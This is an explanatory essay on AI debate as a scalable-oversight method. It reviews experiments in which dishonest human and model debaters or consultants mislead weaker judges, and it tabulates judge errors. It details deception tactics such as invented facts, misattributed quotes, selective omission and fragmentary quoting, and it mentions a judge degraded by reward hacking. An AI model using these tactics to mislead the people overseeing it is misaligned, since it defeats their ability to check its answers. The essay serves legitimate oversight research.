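# How dishonest debaters win AI debates, and the errors judges make

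## What is an AI debate, and when has the wrong side won?

An AI debate is a procedure for getting a reliable answer out of systems that know more than the person asking. Two AI systems, or in many experiments two people standing in for them, argue for opposing answers to a question. A judge who knows less than either of them decides which answer is correct. The judge may be a person or a weaker model. Researchers study debate as a form of scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems on tasks where the supervisor cannot check the work unaided. (The word also names a different technique, in which several models discuss a question and take a majority vote. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) draws the distinction: the round-robin kind has no judge to convince.)

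AI debate is meant to address a weakness in the usual way of training AI assistants. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's outputs and training pushes the model towards whatever they rate highly. If the raters cannot tell a true answer from a plausible false one, the model learns to sound right. A debate adds an opponent who knows as much as the speaker and gains by exposing the speaker's errors. By convention, the debater defending the correct answer is called honest and the other dishonest, whatever either of them believes. A verdict is wrong if the judge ends up favouring the incorrect answer.

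### The 2018 proposal

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed AI debate in *AI safety via debate* (2018), written at OpenAI. In the game, two agents see a question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements up to a limit, then a human judge picks the agent who gave the most true and useful information. One agent's win is the other's loss. The agents learn by self-play, in which a model competes against a copy of itself, as the strongest Go programs do.

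"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a debate about where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska. Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. If the debate stopped after Bob's first statement, the judge might forget about the passport and think Bali was obviously right. If it stopped one statement later, the judge might choose Alaska without knowing about expedited service. The debate should end only when one side has no reply that it expects to change the judge's mind. The debaters don't list everything relevant to the choice. They follow a single line of argument through a very large tree of possible ones, and if both debaters are strong, that line is evidence about the whole tree.

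Irving and colleagues made this precise by replacing the human judge with an efficient algorithm. Alone, this judge can answer only fairly easy questions. With one adviser, it can also handle questions whose answers are easy to check (the class NP). With two perfect debaters and enough turns, it can settle anything in PSPACE, the much larger class of problems solvable with a modest amount of memory, however long the computation takes. Suppose Alice states how many primes there are below some enormous number, and how many of them lie in the lower half of the range. If her total is false, her count for at least one half must also be false, and Bob points to that half. Alice then splits that half again, and so on until they are arguing about one number, which the judge checks for primality. If Bob plays perfectly, Alice loses unless she starts with the true count. The theorem assumes perfect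 play and a judge who makes no mistake at the last step, and neither assumption holds in debates between people.

The proposal in "AI safety via debate" rests on the assumption that "in the debate game, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie," which is the paper's central claim. The paper treats whether this holds in a given setting as an empirical question. If it does, the hope is that the best strategy for both agents is to tell the truth as convincingly as possible, and that self-play will find it. If it fails for some kind of question, the same training rewards the better liar, because the reward depends only on the verdict.

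In the original game, neither agent has to lie, and both may defend the same answer. Experiments, however, nearly always assign one debater the correct answer and the other an incorrect one. Irving and colleagues recommended this for testing because if the honest player beats any liar, honesty is the best strategy, and an agent trained to play well should learn to be honest. Human players might also prefer to tell the truth, so one of them has to be assigned to lie.

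Irving and colleagues ran their own test on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Two programs saw the image and took turns choosing six pixels to reveal to a small neural network, which judged the digit from those pixels alone. Shown six random pixels, the network named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When the programs chose the pixels and the liar had to commit to a false label in advance, the honest program won 88.9% of the time. The liar's wins clustered on a few digits, such as a 5 passed off as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues attributed this to a rule that debaters could reveal only inked pixels, which kept the honest program from showing the blank patch where an 8 would have had ink. When the liar did not have to commit to a label, the honest program's win rate fell to 74.4%.

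They also listed reasons to worry. Judges may stick with what they already believed. A debate follows only one line of argument, so a refutation may depend on a premise that both debaters accept and the judge does not. A debater much stronger than its opponent may tell lies the opponent cannot refute, which is one reason to use two copies of the same model.

### Debates about a story the judge cannot read

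Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) had the first substantial success with people, in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. They recruited 19 people at New York University, 12 of them undergraduates from its debate team, as both debaters and judges. The questions came from QuALITY, a set of hard multiple-choice questions about long stories. The researchers kept questions that most readers got wrong after 45 seconds with the story but that every reader with unlimited time got right. Each debate set the correct answer against the wrong option that careful readers most often identified as tempting.

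The debaters had read the story and the judge had not, a setup called hidden-text debate. The difference in access stands in for the difference in ability between a future AI system and its overseer. The stories were obscure science fiction, so judges could rarely guess the answer in advance. In 91% of debates, they initially gave each answer a 45% to 55% chance of being correct.

The judge began each debate by stating credences, the probabilities they gave each answer. Both debaters then wrote opening statements without seeing each other's, and after that everyone took turns. A debater could write at most 750 characters a turn, including at most 250 characters of verbatim quotes. The system highlighted these quotes so that the judge knew they were real. The judge could ask questions, request particular passages and update the credences, which the debaters saw. After each round the judge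 either stopped or took a small penalty to continue. Each debater, honest or not, scored more the higher the judge's final credence in their answer.

For comparison, Michael and colleagues ran consultancies, in which the judge hears a single expert who argues for the correct answer half the time and for the wrong one otherwise. The consultant had twice each debater's character allowance, which kept the amount of argument per round equal. They meant consultancy as a worst case of learning from human feedback, because nobody contradicts the expert.

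Judges were right in 84% of 154 human debates and 74% of 96 human consultancies. Debates were shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds against 4.0 for consultancies, and revealed about 3.5% of the story. The ten-point difference in accuracy was narrowly significant (p = 0.04). The team added consultancies months after the debates had begun, with a somewhat different mix of participants, but the difference remained significant after accounting for who was judging (p = 0.0487). When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, judges were about equally accurate in debate (78%) and consultancy (80%).

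One question was used in both formats. In "The Cool War", a Russian spy called Pashkov sells small arms to two Cubans, and the judge must decide why. The correct answer is that he wanted them as scapegoats, and the wrong answer is that he wanted them to make trouble for the Americans. Pashkov's remark that "We favor any disturbance close to the United States" seems to support the wrong answer. In the debate, the judge put 70% on the wrong answer after the opening statements, mistakenly believing, as the judge later admitted, that the honest debater's evidence did not mention arms. The honest debater then cited the passage in which Pashkov steals an invoice from the Cubans and drops it in a stolen car, and linked this to their later arrest. The judge noticed that the dishonest debater had not contested any of this and finished at 99% for the correct answer.

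The consultancy judge, who heard only the dishonest side, asked for the opening of the story, the ending, and whatever a liar would cite for the other answer. The consultant mentioned the arrest and even quoted Pashkov pocketing the invoice, but never showed where the invoice ended up. After eleven speeches the judge favored the wrong answer 60–40, remarking that evidence might be missing. The team chose this pair of transcripts because it was striking, so it illustrates the mechanism but not how often it operates. Overall, dishonest human consultants deceived their judges 40% of the time.

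That leaves the 16% of human debates, roughly 25 of them, in which a well-informed opponent was present and the wrong side won anyway.

### Model debaters, then and since

In early 2024, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues) kept the QuALITY stories and the hidden text but had language models, chiefly GPT-4-Turbo, argue both sides. Debates ran for three rounds, with both debaters writing at once and each argument capped at 150 words. A tool marked which quotes really appeared in the story. To make debaters more persuasive, the team sampled up to 32 versions of each argument and had another model pick the one most likely to win over a judge. In the main comparison, with 16 versions, model judges reached 76% accuracy and human judges 88%. Consultancy gave 54% and 78%, and judges who saw only the question got 48% and 60%. More persuasive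 debaters made judges more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made them less accurate. These results were encouraging for the claim that lying is harder, but the debaters were models tuned to be honest and had not been trained to win.

Later results are more mixed. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of little-known scientific and technological topics, with no hidden text, before lay judges, about half of whom started from a false general belief. Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, so the wrong side still won more than two debates in five. Consultancy did not improve accuracy (51.3% before, 48.8% after). Among model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be chance (p = 0.068).

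Two other papers challenge the founding assumption more directly. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), researchers at Brown University wrote rhetorical tricks into debates about detective mysteries with known culprits. Across 369 participants, the tricks together shifted judgements towards whichever side used them. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) used a model's verdicts as the training reward. When this judge was deliberately weakened, it became less reliable as training went on, and the decline was worst when it saw an answer with no criticism of it.

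### Four sources of a wrong verdict

A lost debate can go wrong in four places, and each calls for a different remedy.

A dishonest debater may win through skill, by finding a reading of the story that fits the visible evidence and that neither an able opponent nor a careful judge can refute. Only this kind of win is direct evidence against the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If such wins are common when the debaters are strong, better judges and better honest debaters will not fix the method.

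The honest debater may make a mistake, such as failing to quote the decisive passage or leaving a false statement unanswered. Michael's team and Khan's team each reviewed the debates the honest side lost, and both most often blamed that side's poor use of evidence. Stronger debaters should help, but the dishonest side will get stronger too.

The judge may be at fault, either for missing the refutation when it was made or for stopping before it could be made. Training judges or revising the rules can address this without any change to the debaters.

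The question may also be faulty. "Correct" in these experiments means the option that QuALITY marks as correct, and sometimes that option is arguable or plainly wrong. After each debate, Michael and colleagues asked the debaters, who had read the story, whether the official answer was right. From the replies they estimated that even a perfect judge would be right only about 92.5% of the time. By that estimate, nearly half of the 16% shortfall comes from faulty questions rather than persuasion. That share is probably too high. When the same team reviewed the wrong verdicts individually, they attributed only 13% of them to bad questions. The estimate also treats every arguable question as a coin flip, but Michael and colleagues concede that debaters can often guess which answer the question writer had in mind.

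These causes overlap, so a single debate can have both a weak honest speaker and an impatient judge. Reading the debates that the honest side lost reveals its mistakes. The dishonest side's mistakes are harder to find, because a reader has to look at the debates that side lost, invent a better lie, and guess whether it would have worked. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that some of their 84% may reflect liars who missed their best strategy, so better liars might win more often.

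### Win rate, accuracy and calibration

In an ordinary set of debates, with one honest and one dishonest side each time, the dishonest side's win rate is 100% minus judge accuracy, so if judges are right 84% of the time, the dishonest side wins 16%. Even small changes to this setup can mean that one figure no longer determines the other.

Khan and colleagues define a debater's win rate as how often the judge picks that debater's answer, averaged over both assignments of answers to debaters. Calculating it requires no answer key, and the result depends on the opponent. A debater who often wins with the wrong answer may be skilled at defending wrong answers or may have faced weak opponents. Judge accuracy, which is how often the judge picks the correct answer, depends on the debaters, the judge and the rules together. Khan and colleagues measure it in debates between two copies of the same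 model, so that neither side has the better speaker. In their debates, persuasiveness rose without judge accuracy falling, because debaters improved more at defending correct answers than incorrect ones.

In consultancy, the dishonest side's win rate can also differ from the judges' error rate, because judges sometimes reject an honest consultant when no dishonest speaker is involved. Michael's dishonest consultants won 40% of the time, but judges were wrong in only 26% of consultancies. If the sides were evenly split, judges must have rejected about 12% of the honest consultants. Accuracy also has to be compared with where judges started. Carro's judges reached only 57.6%, against 84% for Michael's, but they began well below 50%, while Michael's began at 50%.

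A calibrated judge who reports 80% confidence is right 80% of the time. Michael and colleagues grouped final verdicts into ten-point bands of confidence and averaged the gap between stated confidence and actual success. The average gap was 0.11 for human debate and 0.17 for human consultancy. Even in debate, judges who claimed at least 95% certainty were right only 88% of the time. The hesitant 60–40 vote in the Pashkov consultancy lowers an accuracy score as much as a wrong verdict at 99–1 would. But an overseer could set aside the hesitant verdict for a second look, and would probably act on the confident one.

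Discarding doubtful verdicts works when judges' confidence tracks their accuracy. When Khan and colleagues discarded human judgments below 75% confidence in their non-interactive debates, accuracy rose to 94% on the 65% of questions that remained. Their model judges were overconfident, so the same filter would let more of the dishonest side's wins through.

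## Which errors lie behind wrong verdicts, and how do we know?

Most of what researchers know about why judges get debates wrong comes from reading transcripts of those debates. A coder reads each transcript and attaches tags from a list, such as "judge ended too early", and the researchers count the tags. Each tag is the coder's opinion about what caused the error, so its value depends on what the coder could see and whether another coder would have chosen the same tag.

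### What the coders had in front of them

Michael and colleagues tagged every human debate and human consultancy that ended in a wrong verdict. A verdict could carry several tags, since a judge may overlook an argument and also stop too soon. Four of the researchers did the analysis, and all four had also debated and judged in the experiment, so they may have tagged some of their own sessions. In describing the error analysis, Michael and colleagues don't report how often coders agreed or say whether two people ever tagged the same debate.

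Besides the transcripts, the coders had forms that participants filled in after each debate, once they had learned the correct answer. Judges explained in their own words why they had been right or wrong, and rated their own reasoning from 1 (critical mistakes) to 5 (totally sound). Debaters explained why they thought they had won or lost, and rated how strong the story's evidence was for each side and how well each side had used it. The debaters' ratings matter because only someone who knows the story can notice that the honest debater left out a decisive passage.

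The people who filled in the form and the coders all knew the right answer. In early trials, the team let debaters decide when to stop, and debates often ended too soon because honest debaters overestimated how strong their case looked. The team suspected the cause was the "curse of knowledge", the difficulty of imagining what it is like not to know something. Coders face the same difficulty when they decide whether an argument was so clear that the judge should have caught it.

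Khan and colleagues read the transcript and the judge's written explanation for every case in which a human judge picked the wrong answer. They had selected judges partly for the quality of their explanations. Because the judges received no feedback after the initial training, they explained their choices without knowing which ones were wrong. This makes the explanations less affected by hindsight, though the researchers still read them knowing that the verdicts were wrong.

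### The errors and their frequency

The table below lists all fifteen categories that Michael and colleagues used, with paraphrased definitions. The percentages are shares of the wrong verdicts in each format.

| Where the error lies | Tag | What it means | Wrong debates | Wrong consultancies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Bad question | The question presupposes something false, or the official answer is plainly wrong | 13% | 4% |
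| Judge | Judge inattentiveness | The judge misses a clear argument from the honest debater | 38% | 20% |
| Judge | Misled by intuition | The dishonest debater plays to a false intuition of the judge's | 29% | 24% |
| Judge | Judge ended too early | The judge stops after a single round | 25% | 8% |
| Judge | Judge misinterpreted question | The judge misreads what the question asks | 17% | 4% |
| Judge | Overweights honest debater style | The judge decides on superficial behavior | 13% | 8% |
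| Judge | Last-minute swing | The judge changes sides and stops at once | 8% | 4% |
| Judge | Judge bias/pathos | Rhetoric and style persuade the judge | 8% | 8% |
| Judge | Cannot extract key evidence | The judge fails to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant | – | 52% |
| Honest debater | Suboptimal honest evidence use | The honest debater leaves out important evidence when it matters | 46% | 20% |
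| Honest debater | Lack of clash | The debater does not respond to the other side | 21% | 0% |
| Honest debater | Honest debater lies | The honest debater says something false and the judge finds out | 8% | 4% |
| Honest debater | Debate is confusing | Even an attentive judge would have trouble following | 4% | 4% |
| Subtle | Focuses on semantics | The question turns on slight differences in meaning | 8% | 0% |
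| Subtle | Correct answer is implicit | The answer takes large inferences or guesses beyond the text | 4% | 8% |

The debate column adds up to 242%, so the average lost debate carried about 2.4 tags. Lost consultancies averaged about 1.7.

Because one debate can have several tags, the published table cannot show whether judges or honest debaters were more often at fault. In their summary, Michael and colleagues attribute 46% of the errors in human debate to mistakes by the honest debater, but that is the share for only one tag, weak use of evidence. All four honest-debater tags together appear 19 times across the 24 lost debates. Honest debaters therefore made mistakes in between 46% of the losses, if the tags overlapped as much as possible, and 79%, if they never overlapped. Judges made errors in between 38% and 100% of the losses.

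Some tags are also much more objective than others. The log shows whether a judge stopped after one round or immediately after changing sides, so any two coders would agree on those two tags, which cover a third of the lost debates. To tag a judge as inattentive, a coder has to decide that an argument was clear, and to tag one as "misled by intuition", a coder has to guess what the judge was thinking. Weak use of evidence falls somewhere in between, because a coder can check whether a passage exists and went unquoted but has to guess whether quoting it would have helped.

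The "bad question" tag covers only questions with a false presupposition or a plainly wrong official answer. When debaters rated the official answers, they called 10% of them disputable and only 3% more wrong than right. A merely disputable question could be tagged "focuses on semantics" or "correct answer is implicit", or get no data tag at all. This partly explains why so few wrong verdicts carry the "bad question" tag, even though the debaters' ratings implied that faulty questions caused more of them.

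In Khan and colleagues' debates, where language models argued both sides, the most common error was a weak argument from the debater with the correct answer, usually because that debater chose poor quotes. In their consultancies, the judge most often failed to get key quotes out of the consultant arguing for the wrong answer. These errors correspond to the most frequent tags in Michael's two columns, at 46% and 52%. Khan's team concluded that the model debaters were what held accuracy down.

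The agreement is some evidence, because one set of debaters was mostly students and the other was language models, but it isn't an independent replication. Both teams used QuALITY stories that the judge could not read, so quotes were nearly all the hard evidence a judge got, and bad quoting would be a leading cause of failure under almost any coding scheme. The two teams also shared a senior researcher, and Khan's team knew the earlier results when they did their own analysis. Their 953 test-phase judgments also amount to fewer than 953 independent cases. Each judge received a batch of 47 questions, and in the non-interactive formats the transcript was fixed in advance, so one badly argued transcript could mislead several judges and be counted several times.

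### How much can 24 debates show?

Michael and colleagues publish percentages without counts, but we can work out the counts. Judges got 16% of 154 debates wrong, which is 24 or 25. Every percentage in the debate column fits a total of 24 cases: 46% is 11, 38% is 9, 29% is 7 and 25% is 6. With 25 cases, the table would show 12% and 16% where it has 13% and 17%. The same reasoning gives 25 wrong consultancies out of 96.

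The most common error in the table, suboptimal evidence use, was a factor in 11 of the 24 lost debates. If those 24 are a random sample of all the debates that would go wrong under the same rules with the same kind of people, the 95% Wilson interval for its share of losses is 28% to 65%. The intervals are 21% to 57% for judge inattentiveness, 15% to 49% for misled by intuition, and 12% to 45% for stopping after one round. These ranges overlap, so the order of the four categories is uncertain. If a second coder had moved two debates from "suboptimal evidence use" to "judge inattentiveness", the top two would have changed places.

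These intervals are too narrow because they assume that the lost debates are independent. The debates averaged nearly three per story, and errors also cluster by judge. The two best judges were right in all 36 of their combined debates, while the others got 24 of 118 wrong, or about 20%. A figure like 38% for inattentiveness may therefore partly reflect the habits of a few judges.

Shares of errors cause another problem when the two formats are compared, because consultancies go wrong more often. Dividing by the number of sessions instead of the number of errors gives rates:

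| Tag | Cases in 154 debates | Per 100 debates | Cases in 96 consultancies | Per 100 consultancies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All wrong verdicts | 24 | 15.6 | 25 | 26.0 |
| Suboptimal honest evidence use | 11 | 7.1 | 5 | 5.2 |
| Judge inattentiveness | 9 | 5.8 | 5 | 5.2 |
| Misled by intuition | 7 | 4.5 | 6 | 6.3 |
| Judge ended too early | 6 | 3.9 | 2 | 2.1 |
| Cannot extract key evidence | – | – | 13 | 13.5 |

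Inattentiveness accounts for 38% of errors in debate and 20% in consultancy, but it occurs at about the same rate in both. "Misled by intuition" also accounts for a larger share of errors in debate, though it occurs less often there.

The rate for weak use of evidence needs another adjustment, because every debate has an honest side but only about half of the consultancies had an honest consultant. Given how often dishonest consultants won, only about six of the 25 wrong verdicts in consultancies came from judges who rejected an honest consultant. The five consultancies tagged for weak use of evidence by an honest consultant should all be among those six. The adjusted rate is about 10 per 100 honest consultancies, compared with 7 per 100 debates. The difference means little with numbers this small, but the rates no longer suggest that honest speakers use evidence worse when they have an opponent.

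How often an error occurs also limits how much fixing it could help. Early stopping and last-minute swings together account for eight debates, or about 5 in every 100. A rule that prevented both and corrected all eight verdicts would raise accuracy from 84% to about 90%. The gain would probably be smaller, because some of the eight debates likely had other problems too.

### Would a second coder agree?

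In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, 369 participants each judged a debate about a detective story and could then explain their choice. Of these, 245 did, and the researchers coded the 242 explanations that were in English. They drafted a list of tags after reading about a dozen responses and added to it when they found a new kind of reasoning. Two researchers then coded every response independently, and the paper reports how often they agreed.

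The coders made four decisions about each response. First, they chose the judge's main reason from eight codes, such as opportunity or alibi (92 responses), physical evidence (56), suspicious behavior (38) and gut feeling (17), and they could add a secondary code if the judge gave more than one reason. They also recorded what task the judge seemed to be doing (most were looking for the culprit, but some were grading the arguments), whether the judge alluded to bias or faulty reasoning in the debate, and whether the judge expressed doubt.

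The researchers report raw agreement, the percentage of responses where both coders picked the same code. Raw agreement can be high by chance when nearly every response gets the same code. Of the responses coded for doubt, 83% showed none, so two coders who ignored the text and assigned codes at random in the same proportions would still agree 71% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. We can make a rough estimate of kappa from the published counts if we assume that each coder used the codes about as often as they appear in the final tally.

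| Decision | Raw agreement | Expected by chance | Approximate kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's main reason | 80% | 24% | 0.74 |
| Task the judge seemed to be doing | 70% | 46% | 0.44 |
| Doubt | 81% | 71% | 0.34 |
| Allusion to bias or faulty reasoning | 80% | 75% | 0.21 |

Coders agree well on whether a judge relied on a physical clue, but their agreement on whether a judge noticed something wrong with an argument is barely better than chance.

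One debate was about a story in which a necklace is stolen and the thief's heels leave marks in the carpet. The side accusing an innocent colonel pointed out instead that his baggy suit had large pockets. A judge sided against the colonel and wrote that the accusing side was "more persuasive" because of the pockets. The coders classified this comment as identifying a flaw in an argument, but to another reader it looks like praise for one.

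The two coders then met to settle their differences. They reached full agreement on the main reason and on allusions to bias, counting a match on either the main or the secondary code as agreement. For the other two decisions, agreement rose to 84% and 88%. Settling differences this way gives the researchers a single set of codes to analyze, but it doesn't show whether a different pair of coders would have chosen the same codes.

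Michael's interpretive tags require judgments at least as difficult as those that produced the low kappas here. For example, it is no easier to tell from a transcript whether a false intuition misled a judge than whether a judge noticed bias. Nobody has measured agreement on those tags, so their percentages have an unknown amount of coding error in addition to the error from small numbers.

### Errors in debates that came out right

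The coders in both QuALITY analyses examined only wrong verdicts, so even perfect agreement between them would not show which mistakes help explain losing. A mistake does so only if it is more common in lost debates than in won ones. In the debate about Pashkov and the Cubans, the judge's early lapse over the arms resembles the table's "judge inattentiveness", but the judge recovered, so the error was not counted. Honest debaters may also have missed good evidence in many of the 130 debates they won. Researchers could check this with the feedback forms, because debaters rated both sides' use of evidence after both won and lost debates.

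Two newer studies coded correct verdicts too. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* studied proposer-critic debate, in which one model answers a question, a second agrees or disagrees with the answer, and a weaker model judges whether it is correct. The questions were programming problems and visual logic puzzles whose answers a program could check, so the answer key was not in dispute. The researchers scored each judge's written verdict with a questionnaire that varied with the speaker's role and the type of outcome. It asked, for instance, whether the judge had worked through the problem itself, cited what the debaters had said, or constructed an explanation for accepting a wrong answer.

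These questions are about what the judge did, which a reader can largely check against the transcript, and not about why the judge erred. On the programming problems, the researchers reviewed about 20 transcripts for each of four outcomes: correct answers accepted or rejected, and wrong answers accepted or rejected. They picked the problems from one pair of models' results and scored the same problems for the other two pairs. On the logic puzzles, they reviewed every transcript from both pairs of models. By comparing outcomes, they found that the judges who gained nothing from debate checked less for themselves once a critic had spoken, even when their verdicts were correct.

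Sampling equal numbers from each outcome over-represents rare outcomes, so the raw percentages are not estimates of how often a behavior occurs overall. Estimating the overall rate requires weighting each outcome by its actual frequency.

The detective study coded every explanation in English, from judges who were right and judges who were wrong, to see which kinds of reasoning went with correct verdicts. Among the common codes, physical evidence went with correct verdicts most often. But the codes were spread unevenly over the four stories, and 72% of judges were correct on the easiest story compared with 29% on the hardest. All nine judges who relied on spotting an inconsistency chose the true culprit, but all nine had read the easiest story. The researchers acknowledge that the perfect score may reflect the story more than the method.

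### What coding cannot show

A tag records a cause that someone inferred after the debate. To know that a missing quote lost a debate, researchers would have to rerun it with the quote included and the same judge, who by then would know the answer. The judge's own account doesn't solve this, because people often don't know what influenced them. The judge who was impressed by the colonel's pockets had read a version of the debate in which the researchers had padded that side's argument with extra words, and the judge's explanation doesn't show whether the padding had any effect. The researchers could detect the influence of such tricks only because they had assigned participants to padded and unpadded versions in advance and compared the verdicts. Tags are useful for suggesting which changes to test in this way, such as a compulsory second round or a better-prepared honest debater.

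Michael's table also has no tag for a lie that an able opponent and a careful judge could not have caught. Every tag describes a fault in the question, the judge or the honest debater, or a question that was hard to settle. If a dishonest debater did tell such a lie, the coders, who know the truth, would probably find a passage the honest debater could have quoted or a hint the judge could have picked up, and would tag the loss as that person's mistake. The table is therefore not good evidence that debates fail mainly through avoidable mistakes, because its categories allow for almost no other kind of failure.

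Lies that could have won a debate but that no debater told are even harder to count, because they appear in no transcript. Michael and colleagues propose pushing debaters harder to win, so that the dishonest side finds such lies if they exist. They think this may be practical only with AI debaters.

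## How do debaters mislead with evidence?

In a hidden-text debate, the judge learns about the story only from the debaters. A debater can exploit this by inventing a quote or fact, attaching a real quote to the wrong speaker or moment, quoting truthfully but leaving out the part that matters, or drawing a false conclusion from a true statement. Michael and colleagues published eight hand-picked transcripts and a random sample from each format, which together contain examples of nearly all these methods. The examples show how the methods work, but not how common they are.

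### How verified quotes work

In the human debates, the system gave the start and end position of each highlighted quote, counting words and punctuation marks from the beginning of the story. A side panel listed the quotes in story order, so the judge could see which came first and how far apart they were.

Language models write quotes out word by word and can get them wrong. In Khan and colleagues' debates, a model put each quote between tags, and a program searched the story for exactly that text. The program marked the quote as verified if it found the text and as unverified if it didn't. An invented quote could therefore still appear in the transcript, but it would be marked as unverified, and the researchers told the judge to trust only verified quotes.

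This check confirms only that the quoted words appear in that order somewhere in the story. It rejects a faithful quote with one word changed and accepts any real fragment, however short. In a debate about "The Five Hells of Orion", the dishonest debater had to show that a prisoner called McCray felt excitement. The debater highlighted "McCray", "was" and "surprised" as three separate quotes. A reader can tell from the position numbers that one word or punctuation mark is missing between "was" and "surprised". The system accepted all three quotes because each fragment is genuine.

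The check also covers only highlighted text. In the consultancy about Pashkov and the Cubans, the consultant typed long stretches of dialogue as ordinary text in quotation marks. After four speeches, the judge refused to accept any more of these "free quotes".

Without limits on quote length, debaters would eventually reveal the whole story, and the experiment would no longer test whether a judge can decide without it. Under the limits, the two debaters together could show about 1.8% of an average story in a round. Both sides have to leave out nearly everything, so an omission is not suspicious in itself. A dishonest speaker can also use the limit as an excuse. The Pashkov consultant cut off a quote about the Cubans' arrest and noted that the quote space had run out.

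### Inventing a fact

In the nine human debates that Michael and colleagues published, some debaters invented facts, but no opponent exposed an invented quote. One debate was about "Cosmic Yo-Yo", a story in which two spacemen who deliver asteroids to rich customers find a woman called Starre living on the one they came for. The judge had to decide what gave her the right to claim it. The honest debater quoted Starre saying that, by common law, small asteroids belong to whoever is on them. The dishonest debater replied that her grandfather had bought the asteroid for her.

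The dishonest debater highlighted only characters' names in the opening statement, and the honest debater pointed this out. The dishonest debater then claimed, again without a quote, that Starre was lying about the law. The judge asked for evidence of the purchase and of the lie, received neither, and ended 99% confident in the correct answer.

Verified quotes helped here because the honest debater could quote a passage that stated the answer almost word for word, while no passage supported the invented purchase. An invented fact is harder to expose when the true answer must be inferred, because neither side can quote a sentence that settles the question.

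### Real words, wrong speaker or moment

The clearest cases of misattribution come from debaters defending the correct answer. In "Stalemate in Space", a spy called Evelyn uses false memories to fool Perat, a telepathic enemy officer. The correct answer was that Perat trusted her because she had fooled him. The dishonest debater argued that Perat had manipulated Evelyn into shooting her father. The honest debater replied that another woman had fired the shot, and quoted Perat's later remark about the trial of a "woman prisoner", who the debater said was the killer.

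The remark is in the story, but the identification was false. According to Michael and colleagues, the honest debater lied, thinking it would help. The dishonest debater quoted passages that placed only Evelyn and Perat on the balcony where the shooting happened, and the judge ended up assigning 99% to the wrong answer.

In "Jupiter's Joke", a convict called Casey travels to Jupiter to trade with scorpion-like creatures. The honest debater wrote that Casey learns on arrival that the scorpions are not ferocious if left alone. The judge noticed from the quote's position number that the line came long before Casey met any scorpions. The debater had also misread where some emeralds were hidden. After the opponent corrected this with a quote, the judge gave 90% to the wrong answer and wrote that the "flat-out lie" was reason enough.

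Position numbers therefore help the judge somewhat with when a line occurs, but not with who is speaking or whom the line is about. For that, the judge depends on the opponent. Exposing a misattribution can also hurt the side with the right answer. The 2018 proposal had the judge vote automatically against a debater caught lying, but Michael and colleagues dropped that rule because honest debaters make mistakes. They found that judges usually voted against a debater caught in an obvious lie anyway.

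### Leaving out what matters

A dishonest consultant may need to hide very little. In "The Cool War", the sentence in which Pashkov drops the Cubans' invoice in a stolen car ends at position 3732, and the consultant's quote begins at position 3760. The consultant's quote about the Cubans' arrest stops at position 5858, and the exchange in which the Cubans claim that a "fat little Russian" framed them begins at 5876. The quotes were genuine, but they left out the two pieces of evidence that would have settled the question, each only a sentence or two away.

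A judge can sometimes uncover omitted text by repeatedly asking for it. In the story "Muck Man", convicts can shorten their sentences by becoming "changelings", people with bodies altered for work on other planets. The judge had to decide what the main benefit of becoming one was. The consultant, arguing for the wrong answer, superhuman powers, highlighted the phrase "advantages of changeling bodies were greater". The judge asked five times to see more of the surrounding text. The consultant first supplied the words before the phrase, then a law about convicts from a little later. When asked for the exact range in between, the consultant gave both ends and skipped the middle. The judge noticed the gap in the numbers and insisted on seeing the rest. The missing words were "hardly anyone wanted to become a changeling", and the judge's confidence in the correct answer, reduced prison sentences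 and efficient labor, rose from 60% to 90%.

That took eight speeches. Michael and colleagues call the outcome atypical for consultancies.

### Why an opponent is better at finding omissions

To expose an omission, the judge in a consultancy has to suspect that something is missing, guess where it is, and ask for it from the consultant, who wants to hide it. In feedback sessions, the participants concluded that asking a consultant for evidence on the other side might not work, because a dishonest one could answer that the story contained none. They advised judges to ask for specific positions in the story, or even random parts that the consultant had not covered.

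An opponent has read the story, knows which passages hurt the other side, gains by showing them, and has its own character allowance for quoting them. In "Stalemate in Space", the dishonest debater quoted a sentence in which Perat never takes his telepathic probe from Evelyn's mind. The opponent quoted the words that follow almost immediately, in which she could elude the probe without much difficulty. In "Jupiter's Joke", the dishonest debater quoted the scorpion queen's "An earthman?" as proof that she hated humans. The opponent added her next words, "Like Pard Hoskins?", which suggest that she was angry at one particular man. Each correction took a single turn. The honest side lost both debates because of its own false statements.

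The most common tag in lost consultancies, at 52%, was the judge's failure to get key evidence from a dishonest consultant. It applied to about two thirds of the cases that dishonest consultants won. Michael and colleagues expect the problem to grow with larger bodies of evidence and more skillful experts.

The 52% figure can't be compared directly with debate, because the tag applies only to consultants. When a decisive passage never came up in a debate, coders would have recorded it as weak use of evidence by the honest debater. A fairer comparison counts every wrong verdict in which important evidence didn't reach the judge, whoever was to blame. There were 11 of these in 154 debates (about 7 per 100) and 18 in 96 consultancies (about 19 per 100). In 13 of the 18, a dishonest consultant kept key evidence back, and in the other five, an honest one left out something important. The counts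 are small and rest on coders' judgment, but they suggest that an opponent prevents more than half of these failures, and that the rest depend on how well the honest debater chooses quotes.

### True statements, false conclusions

Showing the judge the missing passage does not help if the dispute is about what the passage means. In "The Spy in the Elevator", people have lived in sealed towers since an atomic war. The judge had to decide why a man never leaves his apartment building, and the correct answer was that he fears radiation. GPT-4, acting as a consultant, argued that the man is locked in, and quoted passages in which a spy takes control of the elevator. The spy does this on the day the story takes place, so it doesn't explain why the man never leaves.

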